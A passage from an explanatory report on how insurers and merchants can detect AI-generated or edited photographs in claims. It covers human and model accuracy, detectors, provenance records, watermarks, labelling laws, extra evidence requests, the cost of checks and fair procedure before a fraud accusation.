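| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% | 11.0% |

On images from the three hardest generators, people were about as accurate as chance. They did not improve over the 20 images, and looking longer didn't help. The quickest fifth of answers took about 12 seconds and were right 72.0% of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 60.6% of the time. The slow answers probably took longer because the images were hard.

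People's errors also varied with the type of evidence. They wrongly rejected 51.3% of real receipts, the highest false alarm rate in the study, compared with 38.0% of real photographs of car damage. For broken electronics, they rejected 31.2% of real photographs but accepted 43.1% of generated ones.

The comments on the receipts help explain the result. People who rejected a genuine receipt pointed to creases that didn't join up, warped edges and badly aligned text, all of which are normal on crumpled thermal paper. Tan and colleagues conclude that people need practice in recognising what real receipts look like, and that telling them to look for odd text wouldn't help because they already do.

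### Why the models accept nearly everything

The four models made a different kind of error. They rejected no real images in 800 decisions, but they caught only 44.1% of the generated ones on average, from 32.2% for GPT-5.1 to 57.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. On images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the hardest generator, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL caught fewer than one in fifty.

The models made no errors on real images, but their actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, because the 800 decisions covered only 200 photographs. The photographs also came from public datasets and web searches, so some may have been in the models' training data.

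The models' confidence ratings were also a very poor guide to their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 7, people were right about 30% of the time when they rated their confidence at 2, and 82% of the time when they rated it at 7. The models rated nearly every answer 6 or 7, and their most confident answers were often their least accurate. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at level 5 and only 29% at level 7.

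Part of this comes from the make-up of the test. Six out of seven images were AI-made, so a model that confidently answers "real" by default will do badly. In a claims department where 2% of pictures are AI-made, GPT-5.1 would get more than 98% of its answers right while still missing two-thirds of the generated images. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a vendor's accuracy figure for ordinary claims.

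The models' reasons are no better as evidence. When GPT-5.1 answered "real", 96% of its explanations were stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of visible AI artifacts, with no detail specific to the picture. People used such phrases in 14% of their "real" answers. They more often mentioned everyday experience, which sometimes caught what the models missed. One generated image showed burnt toast plated beside freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food that way, while all four models called it real with a confidence of 6 or 7.

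### Combining people and models

People and models tend to misjudge different images. Tan and colleagues measured this with a correlation, which is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they misjudge exactly the same images. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models.

Asking several models is a poor substitute for asking a person, because the models often miss the same images. The four models all missed the same 38.8% of the generated images. If their errors had been independent, that share would have been about 10%.

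Adding people to the models helps more. On 18.8% of all images, most of the people were right and most of the models were wrong, and the reverse was true on another 10.4%. Both majorities were wrong on 15.2%. The best possible combination would therefore get about 85% right, but only if someone could always tell which majority was right when the two disagreed. A handler working alone would also do worse than the group of people in this comparison.

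In this test, a model's verdict of "synthetic" was always correct, which suggests giving it weight even when the handler sees nothing wrong. A verdict of "real" deserves very little weight. Suppose that 5% of pictures are AI-made and that a model catches 44.1% of them without ever raising a false alarm. A verdict of "real" then lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from 5% to about 2.9%, or only to 4.7% if the claimant used the generator that was hardest to detect.

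All the false pictures in the study were fully generated, whereas a claimant can edit a real photograph of her own car. The participants were lay people, but Milliman's experienced professionals did no better than chance on manipulated damage photographs, so there is little reason to expect more from trained handlers. OpenAI and Google have since released newer image generators, so the figures probably overstate how well people can judge a picture today.

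Multimodal models have also improved. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems on 600 AI-made or edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs. Eight general-purpose multimodal models caught 51.9% of the fabrications on average and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the genuine photographs. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60.0% and wrongly flagged 1.6%. But MiniMax-M3 wrongly flagged 16.6%, so a photograph that a model flags may still be genuine.

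These results may also be too favourable for claims work, because most of the pictures were about news and public life. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign was known to have survived the wildfire. There are no news reports to help a model check a photograph of a claimant's damaged bumper.

### What a detector measures

A detector learns from a large collection of images labelled as real or AI-made. It gives a new image a score, usually between 0 and 1, and classifies it as AI-made if the score is above a threshold, often 0.5. *CO-SPY* (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) divides detectors into two types according to the clues they use.

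Artifact detectors look for traces that generators leave in the pixels. Many generators work on a small version of the picture and then enlarge it, which leaves neighbouring pixels more alike than in a camera image. Semantic detectors look for signs in the content, such as badly drawn hands or a style typical of AI images.

The survey *Methods and Trends in Detecting Generated Images* (Mahara and Rishe, 2025) describes another approach, which passes the picture through an image model and measures how much it changes. A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, can reproduce an AI-made picture more closely than a real photograph, so a small change suggests that the picture is AI-made.

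JPEG compression shrinks a file by discarding fine detail, which is where the pixel traces are. Cheng and colleagues found that two artifact detectors averaged 85% accuracy across many generators but lost about 17 percentage points after slight compression. Two semantic detectors lost only about 2 points but were right around half the time on the latest generators. Messaging apps routinely compress pictures, so a photograph sent through one may have lost the evidence that an artifact detector needs.

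Screenshots cause a different problem, because they include captions, buttons and other material around the picture. Yu and colleagues tested 126 AI-made images as they had appeared online and again after cropping. After cropping, detectors caught 5 percentage points more of the images on average, but general-purpose multimodal models, which had been using visible watermarks and captions as clues, caught 12.8 points fewer. A handler with both tools should therefore probably give the detector the cropped picture and the multimodal model the whole screenshot.

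### New generators

A detector learns to recognise the generators in its training data, and new generators appear every few months. In 2020 researchers trained a detector on the output of one generator and found that it recognised images from several others. That detector, now known as CNNDetect, was one of three that Tan and colleagues ran on SLED-1400. It caught 1.2% of the 1,200 generated images. UnivFD, from 2023, caught none, and ViT-Det caught 9.2%. All three accepted at least 97.5% of the real photographs, but they also accepted more than 90% of the generated images.

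Newer detectors have the same weakness. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 published detectors on 126,600 images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026, along with as many real photographs, in *AIGI-26*. Most performed near chance, and three caught no more than 0.2% of the AI-made images. Adjusting the threshold wouldn't have fixed this, because most detectors gave AI-made images scores hardly higher than those of real ones.

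After the researchers retrained the detectors on 12,660 of the new images, CNNDetect caught 86.6% of AI-made images, up from 9.4%, so its training data had been a larger problem than its design. However, it also began to misclassify 16.9% of real photographs as AI-made. The team's own detector was the most accurate, at 88.5%, but its accuracy fell to 69.8% and 68.3% on two other collections of images.

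The scores of one detector in the comparison, LTD, varied widely. As released, it caught 3.7% of the AI-made images. After retraining, it caught 97.8% and accepted about three-quarters of the real photographs. On another collection, though, the retrained version rejected 90% of real photographs. An insurer that bought it because of the 97.8% figure could have wrongly accused most honest claimants.

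Detection rates can also differ widely between generators of similar age. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a test on scientific figures, one detector caught 95% of the images made by a GPT model and 12% of those from Google's Nano Banana. Scientific figures are unlike claim photographs, but a claims handler has the same difficulty because they don't know which generator the claimant chose.

When a detector passes an image, the result is informative only if the supplier has trained the detector recently on the generators that claimants use and has tested it on images sent through a messaging app. An insurer can test the detector by running it on photographs taken before image generators existed, which gives a false alarm rate, and on new fabrications the insurer makes, which gives a miss rate.

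### Edited photographs

SLED-1400 and AIGI-26 tested all their detectors on fully generated images. An edited image contains less generated content to detect, because most of the picture came from a real camera. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) took detectors trained on fully generated images and tested them on photographs in which AI had replaced one region.

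The study used AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one collection, the detectors ranged from 0.47 to 0.86, and the best ones caught medium-sized and large edits most reliably. The size of the edit matters for claims. Edits made with Adobe Firefly covered 5.5% of the picture on average in the study, roughly the space that a dent might occupy in a photograph of the back of a car.

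Commercial detectors can also become much less accurate when only the edited patch of an image differs from the original photograph. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) found that the accuracy of two commercial detectors fell from over 90% to about 55% on such images, and people's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 56.2%.

The clearest test gives a system both an edited picture and its original, because a useful system has to reject the edit and accept the original. Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems on 20 such pairs, and for 17 of the pairs most of the systems accepted both pictures. According to the Chinese outlet Dazhong News, someone had already submitted one of the edited images as evidence that a fire hazard outside a shop had been cleared. The original shows two parked vehicles, which are missing from the edit. None of the 24 systems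 accepted that original and rejected the edit.

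## Asking for evidence that is harder to fake

When a handler can't tell whether a photograph is genuine, the next step is to ask for more evidence. A good request is easy for an honest claimant to meet and hard for a dishonest one. Stronger requests usually take more time or money and shut out more honest people, so it makes sense to start with quick, inexpensive ones.

### More photographs, and the original file

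A driver needs a minute to photograph the car from two more angles. Asking for these photographs works well against someone who copied a picture from a sales listing, because that person usually has no other view of the object, but badly against someone whose image model can keep the car consistent across pictures. Some honest people can't send more photographs, such as a buyer who threw the spoiled meal away or a driver whose garage has already fitted a new bumper. Rental firms can plan for this by taking photographs at check-in and check-out.

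The handler can also ask for the original file instead of a screenshot or a copy sent through a messaging app. The original keeps its metadata, the fine pixel detail that some detectors depend on, and any provenance record. Asking for it takes almost no effort, but it only helps if the insurer's upload system doesn't alter the file. Many people don't know how to send an original, so failing to send one is weak evidence against them.

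### How a provenance record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group, publishes the main standard for provenance records, which it calls Content Credentials. If the driver photographs her bumper with a Google Pixel 10, which follows the standard, the camera app writes a list of statements about the picture, including how it was made. The app also computes a hash, a short number that changes if even one pixel changes, and adds it to the list. It then signs the list with a private key, a secret number kept in the phone's security chip.

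Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which is in a certificate attached to the file. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains that Google issues the certificate only after confirming that the key belongs to a genuine camera app on a genuine phone. The phone also has a secure clock that the user can't change, so it can add a trusted timestamp even without a signal.

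If the driver then crops the picture in Google Photos, the app adds the edit to the record and signs it again. Google says the app does this for both AI and ordinary editing tools. The new record includes the old one, but usually not the uncropped picture. The insurer can see that the app checked the original's signature at the time, but can't repeat that check without the original file.

Edits made in programs that don't support the standard can leave gaps in the record. If she crops the picture in one of them, the record may not include the crop, and the hash no longer matches. If she then opens the file in a program that does support the standard, that program signs the cropped version, and its signature implicitly covers a change made elsewhere.

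The insurer's software recomputes the hash, compares it with the recorded one, checks the signature and looks up the signer on a list of trusted signers. A record that passes shows which program last signed the file and that the file has not changed since. It may also show how the picture was first made, because C2PA requires a record to distinguish, for example, an AI-generated image from a camera photo.

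A valid provenance record doesn't show that a claim is true. C2PA warns that provenance information can't establish whether content is accurate. A buyer who rips a shirt on purpose and photographs it will still get a valid record. The record doesn't identify the photographer either. Pixel phones use a new key for every picture to protect privacy, so the signatures on three photographs of a bumper won't show that they came from the same phone.

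The signature can also be trusted only if the phone is secure. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that it depends on an app and operating system with up-to-date security patches. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-made image that passed verification as an unedited Pixel photograph. A valid record is good evidence that a camera took the picture, but a handler with other reasons for suspicion should keep investigating.

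### Apple's digital negative

Apple's Reference Image, introduced in September 2026 with the iPhone 18 Pro (Apple, 2026), signs the picture at an earlier point. *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) describes how it works. The owner switches the camera to a special mode, in which the sensor signs its raw data before the rest of the phone can alter it. The sensor also signs the earliest time it could have taken the picture, and the phone soon adds the latest possible time.

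If the owner later chooses to "develop" the picture, Apple's servers check the signatures, process the raw data just enough to make it viewable, and sign the result. This gives her a reference image that she can't edit, alongside her ordinary photograph. An insurer comparing the two would see if a dent was only in the editable one. The two times show when she took the picture, but not when the damage happened.

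Apple also runs a private AI model that checks whether the raw data looks like the output of one of its sensors. If pictures from one phone differ too much from what the sensor should produce, Apple can revoke all of that sensor's images. An insurer might therefore find that a picture it relied on last month no longer passes verification.

### Invisible watermarks

A generator adds a watermark such as Google's SynthID by making changes to pixel values that are too small to see, and a matching detector later looks for the pattern. Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos this way by May 2026, according to its *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*.

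OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company adds both a watermark and a signed record. The watermark holds much less information than the record but is more likely to survive a screenshot, a resize or a change of file format.

Most checking tools recognise only their own company's marks. EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, found this limit in the tools from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok's owner ByteDance, so a handler may need to try several. OpenAI's tool accepts images, audio and PDFs, so it is useful for receipts too. Google now sells businesses a service meant to spot AI content from its own and other popular models, and lists insurance fraud as one of its uses.

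A mark shows that a particular company's tools produced or processed the file. OpenAI warns that its checker does not confirm that content is accurate, unedited or in the right context. Honest claimants will probably submit more marked pictures as AI editing becomes standard on phones. Apple said in September that a software update before the end of the year would add the SynthID watermark to most edited images, depending on the edit. A driver who uses her phone to erase a passer-by may send in a watermarked photograph of a real dent. The handler can ask for the unedited picture.

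### When the check finds nothing

Most photographs have no record because most cameras don't make one. If a picture did have a record, the claimant may have removed it deliberately, or a messaging app or the insurer's own website may have removed it. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without a record, and says it doesn't intend to create a two-tier system.

A missing watermark does not show that a picture is real, because some generators add none and compression or cropping can destroy one. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 submitted pictures are AI-made and that half of those have a watermark the insurer can read. The check finds ten, and the other ten are among the 990 pictures with no readable watermark. Finding no watermark therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made from 2% to about 1%. If only a tenth of the AI-made pictures have a readable watermark,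 the chance falls only to 1.8%.

C2PA partly addresses stripping. If someone removes the record from a file, a checker can use a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture to find a copy in online storage. This only works if the maker stored a copy and the watermark or fingerprint still matches.

Someone can also display a fabricated picture on a monitor and photograph it with a phone that signs its pictures. The new file will have a valid signature and today's date because a camera really did take it. The original watermark may not survive. EBU saw Google's checker miss a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made image.

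Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* records information that helps show whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis looks for photographs of screens, although specialist capture apps have done so for some time. A handler may notice glare or the screen's pixel grid. If not, the best response is to ask the claimant to move the camera around the object.

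### Which products sign or mark pictures

By December 2026, support for signing pictures was uneven, particularly among phones. Besides Sony, camera makers including Leica, Nikon and Canon have products that can sign pictures, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*.

| Product | What it adds | Main limit for claims |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | A signed record on every JPEG photograph from its own camera app | Other camera apps may not sign |
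| iPhone 18 Pro | A signed reference image | The owner must switch it on; no capture in the EU or China at launch |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 | A signed record on pictures made or edited with generative AI | Nothing on ordinary photographs |
| Supported Sony cameras | A signed record and a depth check | Paid licence; no video |
| OpenAI's image tools | A signed record and SynthID | Older images may have neither |
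| Google's image tools | SynthID, and signed records on a growing number of tools | Heavy edits or compression can hide the watermark |
| Meta's image tools | Meta's own watermark, Content Seal | Heavy cropping can remove it |

Google also announced signed video for the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 in May. The cheapest iPhone 18 Pro costs $1,199, and Sony charges $24.99 a year for its signing licence, so hardly anyone will buy either to make a small claim. A firm that paid quickly only when claimants sent signed photographs would favour people with expensive new phones. It could more easily use signing cameras for its own pictures, for example when an engineer photographs a car.

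### What labelling laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. People who use such systems professionally must visibly label deepfakes, as SCL's *European Commission publishes first draft of Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission.

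The professional labelling duty doesn't cover a driver who adds a dent to a picture of her own car for a private claim. A car hire firm that did the same would probably have to label the picture, because the Act's definition of a deepfake includes misleading images of objects. But a firm committing fraud is unlikely to comply. The EBU's statement that all AI-made or modified content in the EU now needs a label is therefore too broad. A handler who believed it might take an unlabelled picture for a real one, a mistake that Lynch and Hanna call the "implied truth effect".

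To help companies comply, the Commission published a voluntary code (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have since judged the code adequate for showing compliance. Google announced in July that it was signing the code (Massin, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, 2026).

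China's rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. According to Wu and colleagues, the rules require covered services that generate or distribute AI content to use both explicit labels that people can see and implicit labels in the file's data. Chinese authorities detained someone for publishing a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing even though the post had an AI label.

Under these laws, more AI pictures should start out with a mark. But the EU's transition period ended only this month, and neither set of rules can force a claimant to use a compliant generator or ensure that the mark is still there when the picture reaches the insurer.

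### Taking the picture inside the firm's app

A firm can use guided capture to remove the opportunity to edit a picture between taking it and sending it. The firm's own app opens the camera, shows an outline for each required view, blocks pictures from the phone's gallery and uploads each shot immediately. A claimant would have to tamper with the app or the phone to alter a photograph before the firm received it. The app can also reject unusable pictures, so the handler doesn't have to ask for another because the number plate was out of frame.

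Other developers can use the Android security checks that Google uses for the Pixel camera, so an insurer's app could confirm that it is running on a genuine phone and sign its own pictures. The app should also check for photographs of screens, since these are the simplest remaining way to get around it. Some apps also record location, but Gregory considers location data potentially inaccurate and a privacy risk, and praises Apple for not relying on it.

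The firm pays to build and maintain the app, and claimants have to install it, give it access to their camera and follow instructions, possibly at the roadside. People with old phones, poor signal or impaired sight may not manage this, and someone claiming for an elderly parent may be miles from the damage. The app also comes too late for some losses, since a householder who photographed floodwater in the kitchen can't photograph it again after it has drained. Firms therefore need to accept older pictures too, perhaps with closer checks.

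### A code, a gesture or a live call

A handler can ask the driver to write a four-digit code on paper and photograph it next to the dent. This used to show that she had access to the car after the request. An image model can now add the paper and the code to an older picture, and the fastest models work in seconds, so even a short deadline gives little protection. Handlers can still use the request to catch people who reuse a picture without editing it. The request costs almost nothing, and almost anyone who still has the object can comply.

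A physical action on video is harder to fake. The handler might ask the driver to run a finger along the crease, walk around to the number plate without stopping the recording, then shine a torch on the dent from the side. The light should move across the metal in a way that fits its shape, and the view of the dent should change as the camera moves. A photograph of a screen fails this test because the picture stays flat.

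Claimants asked for a recorded video have time to generate one with AI, and the fabricated bridge collapse shows that AI-made footage can already be used as false evidence of damage. Checking tools are less developed for video than for images. EBU found that OpenAI's checker does not accept video, although journalists have tried uploading screenshots from a clip. Nvidia's detector looks for statistical traces in each frame and is not limited to one company's generators. Nvidia promises that it will eventually work on live streams, but EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version. Merchants who ask buyers for video therefore get weaker evidence than they did a few years ago.

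In a live video call, the handler can give instructions that the claimant couldn't have known in advance. Someone faking the picture would have to alter every frame in real time and keep a fake dent, for example, in the same place on the object while the camera, light and hands moved. This is harder than editing a file, but real-time face-swapping software already exists, and similar software for objects may well follow. Calls are probably most useful when the handler varies the instructions and keeps a recording to compare with the photographs.

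A live call takes staff time, and the claimant must be free during the handler's working hours, be near the object and share a language with the handler. Some claimants will give up. This makes the benefits hard to measure, because the insurer pays less whether the abandoned claims were honest or false.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims of £650, of which 20 are false, and spends £8 on a video call for each. If the calls stop half the false claims, the insurer saves £6,500, which is less than the £8,000 the calls cost. But if 2% of the 980 honest claimants also give up, about 20 people forgo £13,000 that the insurer owed them. Payments then fall by £19,500, so the scheme looks like a success in the insurer's accounts, although two-thirds of that reduction is money owed to honest customers.

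A vendor's report of fewer claims after a firm introduced guided capture or video calls is therefore weak evidence that fraud fell. A better test would be to assign claimants to the new step at random, then contact a sample of those who dropped out and inspect the damage. Even counting how many people abandon a claim at each step, by age and type of phone, would show which groups the process is shutting out.

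### Seeing the object

Insurers and merchants don't have to rely on a photograph if they have the object returned or send someone to inspect it. An engineer can measure the dent, look for rust that would show it is older than the claim, and compare its height with the bollard's. A merchant can check whether the lamp is cracked and whether its serial number matches the one sold. Inspection is still fallible, because a buyer can return a different lamp or crack the right one before posting it, and an engineer may not be able to tell whether a dent came from this bollard or another.

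A physical inspection is the most expensive check to request for a small claim, and an engineer's visit rarely saves more than it costs on a claim the size of the driver's. A firm may still ask for one when the goods are expensive or cheaper checks have found something specific. A buyer without a car or a printer may struggle to return a bulky item, and a driver who needs her car for work may not be able to wait a week for the engineer.

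### Records that someone else holds

A claimant usually can't alter a record that someone else made for another purpose before the dispute began. Wu and colleagues recommend basing important decisions on such records, an approach that also works for claims. They contrast a screenshot of a bank transfer, which anyone can fabricate, with the ledger that shows whether the money arrived.

For the lamp, the courier may have the time of each scan, the parcel's weight at the depot and a photo of the doorstep. The weight could help disprove a claim that the box was empty, but it won't show whether the lamp was cracked. For the car, the garage may have its own photos and an order for a new bumper. Some cars store speed and braking data from around the time of a collision, although a gentle bump into a bollard may not trigger a recording. A telematics box, which some insurers fit to monitor driving,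 may at least show that the car was in the supermarket car park that evening.

The handler should get the record directly from whoever holds it, since a claimant could forge a copy. Wu and colleagues advise confirming changes to payment details through an independently verified phone number. A handler checking a garage invoice should likewise look up the garage's number, because the one printed on a forged invoice may reach the forger.

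Obtaining records takes time and often requires the claimant's permission, and the record holder may have an interest in the outcome. A courier that would have to pay for a broken lamp has a reason to say the parcel arrived undamaged, and a garage may profit from a larger repair. Relying on records also works badly for people who have few of them, such as those who buy second-hand, pay in cash or repair their own cars.

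## Deciding whether to pay, investigate or refuse

After examining the photograph and asking for more evidence, a handler seldom has proof either way. More often, a check has raised a warning, the claimant has offered an explanation, and the handler must decide whether to pay, investigate further or refuse.

### How often a warning is right

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims with photographs, and 200 of them (2%) rely on fabricated evidence. Its handlers judge the photographs by eye, with the same error rates as the lay people Tan and colleagues tested, who caught 65.4% of the generated images and rejected 35.8% of the real ones. The handlers flag about 131 of the 200 fabricated claims, but they also flag about 3,508 of the 9,800 honest ones, so only 3.6% of the flags are right. If the insurer refused every flagged claim, it would refuse about 27 honest claims for each fabricated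 one.

A flag from these handlers raises the chance that a claim is false from 2% to 3.6%, and a pass lowers it to 1.1%. Neither change is big enough to affect what the insurer should do. The results would be little better for an easier kind of photograph, because people in the study rejected 27.5% of real pictures of defective products, the real pictures they suspected least. A handler's uncertainty isn't a reason for suspicion either, since 94 of the 146 "unsure" answers were about real images, which made up half of those in the study.

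The four multimodal models in that study rejected none of the 200 real photographs, but a model's true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. A model that wrongly rejected 1% of real photographs would accept 200 in a row about 13% of the time. At 1.5%, it would do so about one time in twenty, the conventional statistical cutoff for ruling out a rate.

A false alarm rate of 1.5% would wrongly flag 147 of 9,800 honest claimants. The models caught 44.1% of the fabrications on average, or 88 of the 200, so more than three in five flags could be against honest claimants. The study doesn't show whether the true number of wrongly flagged people is 147 or close to zero. An insurer would need a model to accept about 3,000 genuine photographs without an error to rule out a rate above 0.1%, and even that rate would flag about ten honest people in every 10,000 claims.

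### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself when

p × s × V > c + (1 − p) × f × H

The left side is the average saving per claim, which is the share of claims that are fabricated (p) times the share of those that the check catches (s) times the value of the claim (V). The right side is the average cost per claim, which is the price of the check (c) plus the harm from false alarms. That harm is the share of claims that are honest (1 − p) times the false alarm rate (f) times the cost of wronging an honest claimant (H).

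Suppose again that 2% of claims are fabricated, and that a check costs £2, catches half of the fabrications and wrongly flags 1% of honest claims. For £15 meals, the check prevents an average of 15p in fraudulent refunds per claim, so the delivery app does better to pay without checking.

Out of 10,000 claims of £3,000 each, the check flags 100 fabrications and 98 honest claims. If the insurer refuses every flagged claim, it saves an average of £30 per claim, but the 98 honest claimants lose £3,000 each, an average of £29.40 per claim. Adding £2 per claim for the check brings the total cost to £31.40, so the check does more harm than good.

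The result changes if a flag leads to a £100 inspection that settles the matter. The honest claimant still gets the money, and H falls to £100. The insurer inspects 198 of the 10,000 claims, which adds £1.98 per claim to the £2 for the check. (That figure includes visits to the dishonest claimants, which the formula leaves out.)

| Claim | Average saving per claim | Cost if a flag means refusal | Cost if a flag means a £100 inspection |
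|---|---|---|---|
| £15 meal | £0.15 | £2.15 | £3.98 |
| £650 bumper | £6.50 | £8.37 | £3.98 |
| £3,000 claim | £30.00 | £31.40 | £3.98 |

At a base rate of 2%, sending an engineer to every £650 claim loses money, but sending one only to claims flagged by a cheap check saves money if the check is reasonably good. Handlers with the lay participants' error rates would send engineers to 3,639 of the 10,000 claims, and at £2 per check, their checks would save money only on claims above about £2,900.

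The threshold for inspecting a claim also depends on the base rate of fabricated claims. With the better check, inspecting flagged claims is worthwhile above about £400 if 2% of claims are fabricated, about £1,300 if 0.5% are, and about £160 if 10% are. An insurer therefore needs to know its own base rate to set the threshold.

Firms are most likely to get H wrong. When an insurer wrongly refuses a £3,000 claim, its accounts show a saving of £3,000, so an insurer that counted only its own money would refuse everything it flagged. The claimant can lose much more than the claim. In Which?'s *Our 16-month battle to prove we're not insurance fraudsters*, the comparison site Confused.com says that customers pay 80–90% more on average if they declare that an insurer has declined or cancelled their policy or imposed special terms. On cover that normally costs £500 a year, the increase would be at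 least £2,000 over five years.

Some of that gap probably reflects other differences between these customers and the rest, but even half of it would be more than the bumper was worth. An accusation of fraud does roughly the same damage whether the claim is for £650 or £3,000, so it needs a stronger justification when the claim is small.

### Sorting claims by value and history

Because a check costs about the same for a small claim as for a large one, firms sort claims by value first. Many insurers automatically approve claims below a set amount, according to InsurTech Insights, and the handlers in the Sprout.ai survey thought claims between £501 and £1,000 were particularly vulnerable to manipulation. Once people learn the limit, some will claim just below it, and the share of false claims will rise among those approved automatically. A firm can guard against this by checking a small random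 sample of these claims. Not every check will recover its cost, but the firm will learn whether fabrication is growing.

Firms also sort claims by the claimant's past behaviour. The Indian food delivery company Zomato keeps a "karma score" for each customer and rider and uses both to settle disputes. NDTV's *Deepinder Goyal reveals most common scams customers and delivery riders try* reports on a podcast interview in which Goyal, who then ran Zomato's parent company, described AI images of a fly or a nail in the food, and of undamaged cakes made to look smashed. The scores don't always settle who is at fault. Goyal said "we can never be fully right" and that the company bears the loss 50–70% of the time, according to exchange4media's *What Deepinder Goyal revealed about Zomato on Raj Shamani's podcast*.

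A customer's history is useful because it changes the base rate of fabrication. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 claims come from new customers and 8,000 from established ones, with 100 fabrications in each group. The £2 check finds 50 fabrications in each group, but it wrongly flags 19 honest new customers and 79 honest established ones. A firm that can afford to check only one group should therefore check the new customers.

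All 19 wrong flags then fall on new customers, although 95% of new customers are honest. They include young people, recent immigrants and anyone who has just changed insurer to save money, none of whom has had time to build up a record. A firm that checks only new customers will also find fraud only among new customers, which can make the sorting seem justified. A patient fraudster can build a good score with a few months of honest orders.

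A claims expert told Which? that claiming within a month of buying a policy can be enough to draw a fraud team's attention. That is a fair reason to look more closely, but a handler who then treats the customer's newness as a further reason to disbelieve the photograph is counting the same fact twice.

Customers notice when a firm doubts them. In a November 2021 Which? survey, 10% of home insurance claimants and 6% of car insurance claimants felt that their insurer didn't think their latest claim was genuine.

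### How much evidence an accusation needs

The strength of proof an insurer needs to show fraud depends on who reviews the refusal. The Financial Ombudsman Service, a free body that settles complaints against British financial firms, asks whether the insurer has shown that fraud is more likely than not. Its Australian counterpart, AFCA, expects "clear and convincing evidence" from an insurer that accuses a customer of deliberately giving false information, as Insurance News' *Onus on insurers to prove claimants gave fraudulent details* reports.

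Few checks on photographs meet even the lower standard on their own. A claim flagged by the £2 check has just over a 50% chance of being fabricated if 2% of all claims are, and about a 34% chance if 1% are. The insurer needs at least one more piece of evidence, preferably one that doesn't depend on the picture.

Three disputes over the dates in photographs show what the extra evidence can be. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3332271*, from 2022, the insurer UKI had refused a claim for a stolen laptop. The metadata of two photographs of the laptop dated them after the claim. The customer said that this was the date he had uploaded them, that his phone showed a date several months earlier, and that he had taken them to arrange a repair. UKI recorded the claim as fraud. The customer and his wife said they found this out only when a lender turned them down for a mortgage.

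The ombudsman called the metadata "a very narrow basis" for a finding of fraud. A simple web search had turned up people whose photo dates had changed when they downloaded the files from cloud storage. The dates justified further investigation, but UKI had not done enough of it. The ombudsman told UKI to remove the fraud marker and pay £300. She didn't decide whether the laptop had been stolen, and the couple no longer wanted the claim reconsidered, so nobody established whether they had been honest.

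The date of a photograph also counted against a man who claimed for a stolen fishing reel in August 2024. One of his photographs was taken six days after he made the claim, but he told the investigator who visited him that it was four or five months old and that he owned no other fishing equipment. Lloyds, his insurer, asked him about it again by telephone and email, and he kept saying that it showed the stolen reel. When Lloyds told him the date, he said it showed another reel in his collection. The ombudsman backed Lloyds because the man had passed up several chances to correct his false answers (Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN-5752142*).

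In Australia, AFCA backed the insurer Youi in a dispute over a crash, according to Insurance News' *Out of time*. The driver had contacted Youi to buy a policy at 8.47am, but one of the other driver's photographs of the collision was taken at 8.41am. The photograph's metadata came from someone with no part in the claim, and Youi could compare it with its own record of the sale.

Genuine photographs may also be irrelevant to the point in dispute. A cyclist who said a car had hit him sent Zurich photographs with metadata and GPS data from the ride. But Zurich's records showed that he had doubled the insured value of one bicycle on the day of the accident and added accidental damage cover the next day, two minutes after asking how to claim. In Financial Ombudsman Service decision *DRN-5824761* (2026), the ombudsman accepted the insurer's finding of fraud.

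An insurer that suspects fraud but can't prove it can ask for more information before deciding whether to pay. AFCA let QBE pause a claim from a company whose director had given contradictory times for a crash until the company supplied more information, but found the fraud allegation unproven (Insurance News, *AFCA lets insurer put brake on claim, but overturns fraud finding*). The British ombudsman's review of 2013/14 criticised insurers that suspected fraud, couldn't prove it, and rejected the claim for non-disclosure instead, according to Insurance News' *British insurers 'must prove' fraud suspicions*.

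### Fair procedure before an accusation

Before accusing anyone, the handler should tell the claimant exactly what is in doubt. If told that the file is dated three days after the theft, for example, the claimant can check the phone, find the repair invoice or admit a mistake. A vague statement such as "We have concerns about your evidence" gives an honest person nothing to answer.

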